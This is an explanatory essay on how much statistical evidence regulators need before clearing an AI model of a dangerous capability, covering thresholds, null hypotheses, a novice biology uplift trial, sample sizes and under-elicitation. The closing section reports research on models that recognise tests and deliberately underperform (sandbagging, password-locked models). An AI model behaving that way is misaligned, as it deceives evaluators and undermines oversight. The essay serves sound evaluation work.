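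The arithmetic in this reply is correct, but it depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. The threshold would fall to 0.05% if the true chance were 100 times higher, and rise to 83% if it were 100 times lower. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves this.

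Some safety regulators limit the probability of a disaster instead of putting a value on the harm it would cause. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A regulator that sets such a limit doesn't need to estimate C, but still has to estimate the probability of harm.

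Delay can also lead to deaths and lost knowledge, for example if a restricted model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner. These losses count toward A, the cost of a false alarm. If they made A five times as large while C stayed the same, a threshold of 4.8% would rise to 20%. Some of these losses are permanent, which weakens the case for waiting. But a regulator should not count all of a developer's lost income as a cost to society, because some of those sales will go to competitors. The regulator can also reduce A by letting supervised medical researchers use a model that it withholds from the public.

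The remaining dispute is over who may decide how much risk society should tolerate. Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and safety organisations have taken this decision away from democratic institutions, and have used talk of an arms race and existential threats to justify deploying AI faster and with weaker safety standards. Claims about extreme harm can therefore inflate either side of the formula, since someone who believes that delay would let a hostile country win will also consider a false alarm extremely harmful.

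Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy a technologist's role should end with measuring risk. In practice the boundary is less clear, and Starr also recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, similar to the risks of everyday life.

Koessler and her co-authors agree that regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk limits, but they encourage companies to experiment with limits now. Every company that releases a model already accepts some risk, whether or not it states how much. A legislature could make this choice instead by setting the cost ratio after public consultation and asking technical experts only for the probability of danger.

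Public officials can misuse a threshold too. Kaplow notes that a high standard of proof protects people whom a government wants to punish for political reasons, and that this concern applies in civil as well as criminal cases. A regulator that needed to show only a 1% probability of danger could restrict almost any model from a company it disliked, unless a court could check how it had estimated the probability.

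## Not finding a capability and showing that it is absent

Statistical tests also assign a burden of proof. A researcher starts by assuming a null hypothesis and rejects it only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. By convention, this means that results at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher keeps the null hypothesis, even if there is no evidence for it. Whoever wants to overturn it therefore bears the burden of persuasion, and loses if the test is inconclusive.

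Model M failed all 100 of its trials, but whether a regulator clears it depends on which null hypothesis the regulator starts from. If the null is that M's success rate is below the 1% trigger, rejecting it would take at least four successes in 100 trials. M had none, so the regulator clears it. If the null is that M has reached the trigger, the regulator does not clear it, because a model at the trigger would have a 37% chance of failing every trial, which is far too high to reject the null.

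Each null also has a weakness in a test of this size. If the regulator starts by assuming danger, no model could pass, because even zero successes would not be enough to reject that assumption. If the regulator starts by assuming safety, a model could succeed three times and still pass. A model with a true success rate of 2%, twice the trigger, would have three or fewer successes, and so pass, about 86% of the time.

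The null hypothesis also affects how much testing a developer has reason to do. A very small test can hardly ever overturn an assumption of safety, so a developer who benefits from that assumption has a reason to keep tests small. If the model is assumed to be dangerous instead, the developer has to run enough trials to overturn that assumption.

### How drug regulators reverse the null

The maker of a generic drug has to show that its product delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original. In equivalence testing, drug regulators start by assuming that the two products differ by too much, and the maker has to disprove it. If regulators instead assumed no difference, a small, careless study would be the easiest way to win approval, because it would be the least likely to detect one. The US Food and Drug Administration generally requires the 90% confidence interval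 for the ratio between the two products to lie entirely between 80% and 125%. This interval is the range of values compatible with the data at that level of confidence.

Suppose a small study finds that a generic delivers 95% as much of the ingredient as the original, with an interval from 70% to 129%. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the generic fails the equivalence test because the interval extends past both limits. A much larger study also finds 95%, with an interval from 91% to 99%. The ordinary test finds a significant difference, but the generic passes the equivalence test because the difference is too small to matter.

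In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, AI researchers Zhu and Chang (2026) applied similar reasoning to their own measurements. They checked how often a fault-finding procedure wrongly reported faults in healthy parts of a simulated system. It made no such mistakes on 20 components. They calculated an upper confidence bound of 13.9% instead of reporting an error rate of zero, and compared that bound with a limit of 20% they had set beforehand. The same result would not have met a limit of 10%.

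Another of Zhu and Chang's results shows the difference between the two kinds of test. They compared the results of two ways of choosing faults, and had decided to treat an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2 as practically equivalent. The interval ran from 0.42 to 1.04. It included 1, which means no difference, but it also extended below 0.5, so they concluded that they had not established equivalence on that measure.

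For a dangerous capability, only the upper confidence bound on M's success rate matters, since it is not a concern if M is much worse at the task than the trigger requires. M's developer would have to show that this bound is below 1%. After 100 failures with no successes, it is about 3%.

### Producer's and consumer's risk

Manufacturers deal with the same problem in acceptance sampling, where a buyer inspects a sample from a large batch of goods and accepts the batch if the sample has few enough defects. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts a bad one. Before the inspection, the two sides agree on what counts as a good or bad batch, how many items to inspect and how many defects to allow.

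In a test of an AI model, the producer's risk is the chance of flagging a safe model as dangerous, and the consumer's risk is the chance of clearing a dangerous one. The table shows how often 100 trials would lead a regulator to clear models with different true success rates.

| True success rate | Cleared if no successes are allowed | Cleared if one success is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.5% |
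| 0.5% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% (the trigger) | 37% | 74% |
| 2% | 13% | 40% |
| 3% | 5% | 19% |

If the regulator allows no successes, a model at the trigger has a 37% chance of being wrongly cleared, and a model at a tenth of the trigger has about a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged. Allowing one success nearly eliminates the risk of wrongly flagging the weaker model but doubles the risk of wrongly clearing the model at the trigger. Only more trials can reduce both risks.

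Assuming that a model is dangerous and testing at the 5% level limits the consumer's risk (the chance of passing a dangerous model) to 5%. Assuming that it is safe and testing at the same level limits the producer's risk (the chance of failing a safe model) to 5%. Each approach limits only one of the risks, so a lawmaker who cares about both has to set a limit for each, as buyers and manufacturers do, and ensure there is enough testing to meet both limits.

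The comparison with factory goods is limited because an inspector samples at random from the batch the buyer will receive, while an attacker's tasks don't come from the evaluators' test set. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model's score on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts its score on similar questions but may not predict what it can do in a real attack.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

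The largest laboratory trial of whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology had an inconclusive result of this kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology.

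The participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

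The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions. The AI group also got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

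Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the model's assumptions are right. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. This is suggestive, but they chose the analysis after the trial, when they had seen how few people finished the core tasks, and it treats very different tasks as examples of one kind of work.

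### The trial under both nulls

The researchers designed the trial to detect a benefit, so their null hypothesis was that AI access does not help. The data gave no reason to reject it, since a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about 76% of the time if AI made no difference to the main outcome. A regulator who started from this null hypothesis would treat the models as giving novices no extra ability.

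Suppose the regulator instead assumed that AI access at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The trial cannot rule this out, because the intervals for the main outcome and the pooled estimate both include 2. It would reject the assumption that AI access at least triples the chance, because both intervals end below 3. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a doubling.

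A doubling would raise the internet group's success rate from about 7% to 13%. Lawmakers should decide whether that is too much before a trial begins. Hong and colleagues had not set such a limit, and anyone who sets one now already knows which limits the models would stay within.

The trial also had a high consumer's risk. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% in the internet group and 40% in the AI group, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. The actual success rates were far lower in both groups. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had about a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success and about a 27% chance of missing a tripling.

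### Newer models and newer evidence

The trial tested models from mid-2025, mostly OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, along with later models released while it was running. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026, but researchers have re-examined the original trial.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. One explanation for the low success rates had been that novices lacked practical skill. In the DNA assembly task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 completed the task. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method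 in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

Part of the problem was therefore bad advice from the models, which better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find a larger effect.

Newer models still have trouble with similar work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan complete DNA assembly experiments. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall and failed 14 of the 50 protocol-writing tasks even after ten attempts. The models could often carry out the individual steps but did not reliably combine them into a workable plan. Testing models alone can't show how much they would help a person, but these results are a reason not to assume that the obstacles have gone.

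Computer-based studies have also given mixed results. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 100 people and a RAND exercise on planning attacks, neither of which found a significant benefit from earlier models. But in a 2026 study of eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI may therefore help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical work.

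Luca Righetti, who co-authored the laboratory trial, proposes repeating such trials about every six months. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, he writes that a trial takes far longer than the days or weeks between the end of a model's training and its release, so developers would use quicker tests for each release and check them against the regular trials. He limits the proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for instance by tightening safeguards on a model that runs on the developer's own servers. The first trial cost $1.9 million, but he considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

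### How starting beliefs change the answer

Bayesian reasoning, the method behind the 73% estimate that M is below the trigger, does not require choosing a null hypothesis. It starts with a probability of danger, called the prior, and updates it using the evidence. An inconclusive result can therefore change someone's view without settling the question.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked biologists, biosecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. The forecasters also estimated the risk of a major disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left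 it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

For M, suppose the prior probability of danger is 20%. A dangerous model would succeed on 2% of attempts, and a safe one on 0.1%, perhaps through lucky guesses. Imagine 10,000 models like M. Of the 2,000 dangerous ones, about 265 would fail all 100 trials (2,000 × 0.98¹⁰⁰). Of the 8,000 safe ones, about 7,238 would (8,000 × 0.999¹⁰⁰). The probability that a model with M's record is dangerous is therefore

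265 / (265 + 7,238) ≈ 3.5%.

The failures reduce the odds of danger by a factor of almost seven. The resulting probability that M is dangerous depends on the prior and on how capable we assume a dangerous model to be. The last column of the table below repeats the calculation for a dangerous model that succeeds on only 1% of attempts, which is exactly the trigger rate.

| Prior probability of danger | After 100 failures, if a dangerous model succeeds 2% of the time | After 100 failures, if it succeeds 1% of the time |
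|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 3.5% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| 80% | 37.0% | 61.8% |

A regulator who considers a false clearance 20 times as bad as a false alarm should restrict a model when the probability that it is dangerous is above 4.8%. Starting from a 20% prior probability that M is dangerous, that regulator would clear M if a dangerous model succeeds 2% of the time but restrict it if a dangerous model succeeds 1% of the time. A dangerous model that succeeds less often is harder to distinguish from a safe one, so M's failures are weaker evidence that it is safe.

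The prior can therefore have the same effect as a burden of proof. A developer allowed to set it at 5% has almost won before the test begins, while a regulator allowed to set it at 80% can restrict M even after 100 failures. Past results from similar models can narrow the choice, but M may be more capable than any of those models. A law that relies on this method should specify who sets the prior and the assumed success rates, and require that person or body to set them before anyone sees the results.

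## How much testing a claim of absence needs

A calculation gives the number of trials M's developer would need to bring the upper confidence bound below the 1% trigger, assuming the trials are independent and resemble what an attacker would try.

### The bound after a clean run

A model that succeeds on a share p of its attempts fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p that makes this probability exactly 5%, because a model with a higher rate would be even less likely to fail every trial. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

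p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With M's 100 trials, the bound is 2.95%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n, where n is the number of trials, which gives 3% for M. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule in a medical journal in 1983.

The bound falls below 1% after 299 clean trials, the smallest number for which 0.99ⁿ is under 5%. M's developer can count the 100 trials it already has and run 199 more, as long as a single success at any point ends the attempt. A trigger of 0.1% would take 2,995 clean trials, and a trigger of 0.01% would take 29,956. Keeping the 1% trigger but raising the confidence level to 99% would take only 459.

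### The cost to harmless models

A test that allows no successes also fails many models that are well below the trigger. A model with a true success rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the trigger, has about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing the test. The test's statistical power, meaning its chance of clearing a model that really is below the trigger, is 74% for this model.

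Evaluators can increase a test's power by allowing a few successes and running more trials. Each plan in the table below clears a model whose success rate is at the 1% trigger no more than 5% of the time.

| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of clearing a model with a 0.1% rate | Chance of clearing a model with a 0.5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
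| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

None of these plans works well for a model at half the trigger, because models close to a limit are the hardest to classify. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI, has the same difficulty with much larger samples. On one measure, a test set of 2,000 cases gave an interval from 0.042 to 0.066, which contained the limit, so the verdict was inconclusive.

Evaluators also have to choose a plan before they start. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials but switches to the 473-trial plan if there is one success. A model exactly at the trigger would pass under one plan or the other about 7.6% of the time, compared with 5% under either plan alone.

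### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A sequential test lets evaluators check the results after every trial without raising the error rate in this way. The best-known version is the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two specific possibilities. For M, these could be success rates of 1% and 0.1%.

After each trial, the evaluators calculate the probability of the results so far if M's success rate is 0.1% and divide it by their probability if the rate is 1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. The evaluators clear M if the ratio reaches 20 and flag it if the ratio falls to 1/20. Under this rule, they would clear a model at the 1% trigger at most 5% of the time.

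M's 100 failures bring the ratio only to about 2.5. A run with no successes would reach 20 after 332 trials, and a run with one success would reach it after 587. For a model with a true success rate of 0.1%, the sequential test would need roughly 420 trials on average. The fixed plan with 628 trials flags such a model about as rarely as the sequential test does, so the sequential test saves about a third of the trials.

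Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calculate that the saving can reach 40% on average when the capability is truly absent. They also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract doesn't identify these reports, so it supports a general suspicion of small tests, including M's original one, more than a criticism of any one developer.

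### Testing for several capabilities

Developers usually test for more than one dangerous capability, and each test is another chance to make a mistake. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gives an example in which 20 independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, have about a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. Similarly, if a model is exactly at the trigger for ten dangerous capabilities, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one false clearance is about 40%.

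The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall error rate at 5% across ten capabilities, each test is allowed an error rate of 0.5%. This raises the number of clean trials needed from 299 to 528 per capability, and from 2,990 to 5,280 in total.

If the evaluators allow no successes, harmless models will often fail. A model with a 0.1% success rate on each of the ten tasks would fail any given 528-trial test about 41% of the time and would pass all ten tests only about once in 200 tries.

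Whether a law needs the correction for multiple tests depends on what passing each test does. If a model is exempt from the extra duties only if it passes all ten tests, 299 trials per test are enough without the correction. A model that has reached the trigger for one capability would still have to pass the test for that capability, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The correction is needed when each test lifts a separate set of duties, because any one false pass removes a safeguard.

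Other corrections can require fewer trials. Methods based on the Simes inequality, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also consider, can clear all ten capabilities if each result is significant at the 5% level. In that case, 299 clean trials per capability would again be enough, but these methods assume that the test results are independent or tend to move together. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) accepts that Bonferroni is not the most powerful correction and defends it as the most practical. In a dispute between a developer and a regulator, it is useful that anyone can check Bonferroni's sample-size calculation and that the correction works with tests that evaluators monitor as they go.

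### What larger benchmarks can establish

Kaur applied the same arithmetic to public sets of harmful prompts, counting each harmful answer as a "success". The table shows the chance that a model with a given true rate of harmful answers would produce none when tested. Kaur calls this false certification because a developer might present the clean result as evidence of safety.

| True rate of harmful answers | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
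|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That result would be enough for a trigger of 1%, but it is little evidence against a type of harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

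Comparing how often two models give harmful answers takes much more testing than showing that one model's rate is below a limit. A developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. With AdvBench, the chance is only 22.6%. A developer can therefore have enough evidence to say that its model's rate is below 1% but not enough to say that the model is safer than its predecessor.

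Kaur also calculates a rate below which no benchmark of practical size is informative. Suppose developers can run at most 100,000 prompts and want to know whether a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate or at half that rate. Finding no harmful answers can halve the odds of the higher rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the benchmark and rely on other kinds of evidence.

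These numbers also depend on how bad each kind of error would be. If a regulator considers a false clearance 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and starts with even odds, it needs evidence that divides the odds of danger by 100. Suppose the safe model would give harmful answers half as often as the dangerous one. The regulator then needs 915 prompts in a row without a harmful answer if the dangerous model's rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If the safe model would never give harmful answers, 459 prompts would be enough at the 1% rate. A regulator that sets a required number of trials should therefore state which safe model it used for comparison.

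Adding more prompts is often an inefficient way to get better evidence. In Kaur's example, a single failed red-team campaign divides the odds of danger by nine. If dangerous models gave harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers to reduce the odds as much. But if the campaign would succeed against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, five failed campaigns together would divide the odds by only about 7.6.

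Evaluators can estimate how often a procedure detects a dangerous capability by testing it on a positive control, a model known to have that capability. If the control also failed all 100 of the trials given to M, M's failures would be very weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur reports that developers routinely build such control models but almost never publish how often their tests detect the capability in them. It is harder to estimate how often the procedure is right about safe models, because evaluators first need models they know are safe.

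Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Its formulas are standard and easy to check, as Kaur acknowledges. The rates of harm are assumed, and the success rates of the red-team campaigns are illustrative. The paper therefore shows how large a test must be for a given rate, but not how common any catastrophic behaviour is in real models.

### Many attempts and several steps

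A low success rate on each attempt doesn't protect the public if an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts. Lawmakers who set a trigger as a success rate per attempt need to consider how many attempts a user could make.

Harmful projects also tend to have several steps. Evaluators sometimes divide a long task into milestones, start the model from a prepared position at each one and record whether it reaches the next. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, preprint, 30 October 2026) calculates what failing every run at every milestone shows about the whole task. It re-examines a 2024 test in which two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones.

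The question was how many attempts an AI agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at a 97.5% confidence level. An attempt here means one try at one milestone. The answer depends on what happens after a failure:

- If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record supports the 1% limit for 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185.
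- If the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed, the same record supports the limit for only 10 attempts.

The difference comes from whether a failure erases the agent's progress. After 40 failures, the success rate at each milestone could still be about 8.8% if all four rates were equal. An agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of about 0.006% at that rate. Such a run could begin at 166 points in 169 attempts, so the chance of getting one is about 1%. An agent that keeps its progress needs any four successes, and its chance of having them could exceed 1% by the eleventh attempt.

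The gap widens in longer campaigns. To support a limit of 0.01% over a million attempts, evaluators would need about 1,200 clean trials if failure erased all progress and about 16 million if it erased none. Human misuse is often closer to the second case; for example, a criminal who has stolen a password usually still has it after a later step fails.

Even these figures depend on the strong assumption that the chance of success at each milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test does not check this. Suppose each of two steps has an 8.8% chance of success, but both depend on whether the user knows a particular trick. A user who knows it completes both steps, so the chance of finishing in two attempts is 8.8%, whereas it would be 0.8% if the steps were independent. An analysis listed by MATS,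 a research fellowship programme, also found that the milestone method underestimated true success rates on many real-world tasks.

### Independent trials and representative tasks

M's 299-trial requirement also assumes that the trials are independent. Evaluators often write a few tasks and produce many variations of each, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail the others. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of variations of each task and ρ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

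Suppose M's 100 trials were ten variations of each of ten tasks, with ρ equal to 0.1. They would give about as much information as 53 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise from 2.95% to about 5.5%. The developer would need roughly 570 clean trials to match 299 independent ones. If all ten variations of a task always gave the same result, M would in effect have had only ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model that represents the similarity directly.

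Published results can make it hard to tell what counts as a trial. For its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five answers to each, and found that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal. As Kaur observes, this allows an estimate of the share of prompts that can draw out a harmful answer, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The results do not give the share of answers that are harmful, because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has likewise carried out one trial. A second trial would need a different expert or different starting conditions, with nothing carried over from the first.

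The other assumption is that the test tasks represent the tasks people will attempt. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries, so they do not represent ordinary use. The comparison did not measure how far they differ from real attackers' requests, because no large public collection of those requests appears to exist.

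Some researchers want to replace this assumption with an explicit statistical model. In *Certifiable Evaluation*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues assume that a small number of underlying abilities explain an AI model's scores on all tasks, which would let evaluators predict its performance on untested tasks. According to a summary by Future Ethics, NIST, the US standards institute, asked evaluators in a February 2026 report to choose such a statistical model openly and disclose its assumptions. But Wu (2026) notes that the field still lacks a clear theory of when a finite set of tests justifies a claim about a capability.

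Even when the sampling is perfect, a test can understate an attacker's chance of success. If a dangerous task has 100 versions, and a model always succeeds on one and always fails on the others, its average success rate is 1%. Evaluators who chose versions at random would have a 95% chance of finding the one that works within 299 trials. But an attacker who found it could succeed on every attempt by using it each time. If the evaluators had left that version out of the test set, no number of trials would have revealed it.

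Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, warns that ordinary statistics assume that measuring something does not change it. That assumption no longer holds when a developer's legal position depends on the score, because the developer could train a model to fail the regulator's known tasks while leaving most of the underlying ability in place. Keeping some tasks secret reduces this risk, but evaluators must still deal with the separate problem of weak elicitation.

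### Certifying a model against a fixed limit

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose building these calculations into a formal certificate, in two stages. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must work. The developer must then show that a statistical upper bound on the true failure rate does not exceed the acceptable rate. Others can repeat the test without seeing inside the model, and the developer must repeat it after any material change.

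This places the burden of persuasion on the developer but leaves the value judgement to the authority. It also prevents either side from adjusting the limit after the results are known. Levy and Perl argue that current practice shifts responsibility to users and human overseers, who often lack the means to check a system, and that a certificate would return that responsibility to the developer.

The proposal is less convincing as a way of measuring very rare failures. Levy and Perl illustrate it with an automatic braking system and aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. Showing a rate that low directly would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure, at 99% confidence. To avoid this, they measure how close the system comes to an error in each trial, fit a normal (bell-shaped) curve to those measurements, and use the curve to estimate how often errors would occur.

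The result depends on whether the curve fits the measurements. When researchers tested language models with random spelling mistakes, the measurements often failed the check for a normal distribution. The estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but an error of that size is more than a million times larger than one in a billion. The braking example is a worked illustration, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that full validation would require testing a real deployed system.

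A more basic obstacle for dangerous capabilities is that the method treats failures as random accidents and does not cover deliberate attacks. Regulators could still use its first stage, which fixes the limit, the conditions and the number of trials in advance, and add tests designed to account for attackers.

A regulator would also have to decide how long a certificate lasts. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that an attacker who stays inactive until a system has a permanent certificate can defeat any finite test, however strict. The regulator can limit the damage by continuing to monitor the system and keeping the power to withdraw the certificate.

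## When tests understate what a model can do

The danger from Model M depends on what a skilled user could get it to do, which its 100 failures in testing may not show. Under-elicitation is testing that draws out less capability than a skilled user could, and repeating the tests does not fix it. If the evaluators left out a tool that M needs, M will keep failing for that reason however many trials they run.

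### Causes of under-elicitation

Poor prompts and missing tools are the most familiar causes. They explain why GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% in Project Naptime.

A small computing budget has a similar effect. An AI agent works through a long task by trying a step, reading the result and trying again. Each step uses tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and evaluators usually cap the number of tokens per attempt to control costs. An agent that reaches the cap fails the attempt, even if it was close to succeeding.

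Evaluators who do not fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of the task) may miss abilities that no prompt brings out. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes experiments on models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the ability without the password. When the experimenters had no demonstrations but could grade the model's answers, rewarding good answers often worked too, though less reliably. Abilities that evaluators miss by accident may be harder to recover than ones hidden on purpose.

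Refusals can hide an ability as well, unless the developer gives evaluators a version without safety training.

Outside evaluators often lack that kind of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that many can only send prompts and read the answers, and that they get days rather than weeks to test a model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and the evaluation group Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with no pre-release access have to test the public product. Its safety filters can obscure what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent them from running enough trials.

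Some models can also recognise a test and perform worse on it than they would elsewhere. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that testers could not reliably identify models that another team had trained to underperform. However, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration restored those models' full performance.

### How far scores rise with better elicitation

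Many recent measurements vary the computing budget, which evaluators can change without changing the model or the tasks. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from their private cyber security tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models had gained less from larger budgets, so evaluators had some reason to think that small ones were enough.

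AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon on short cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

Small token budgets distort results most for long tasks, because these need the most tokens. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. One of its tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Evaluators who capped the budget at 10 million could have repeated the test many times and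 seen only failures.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether this holds outside cyber security. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five standard benchmarks, with the same tools and instructions. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those attempts it was told whether its answers were right. The table compares scores at the budgets typical of published evaluations with scores at much larger budgets.

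| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
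| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because evaluators already use large budgets for them. HealthBench's typical budget is tiny, but a budget hundreds of times larger still made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues could not tell whether the models had reached the limit of their medical knowledge or whether the tools and grading held the scores down.

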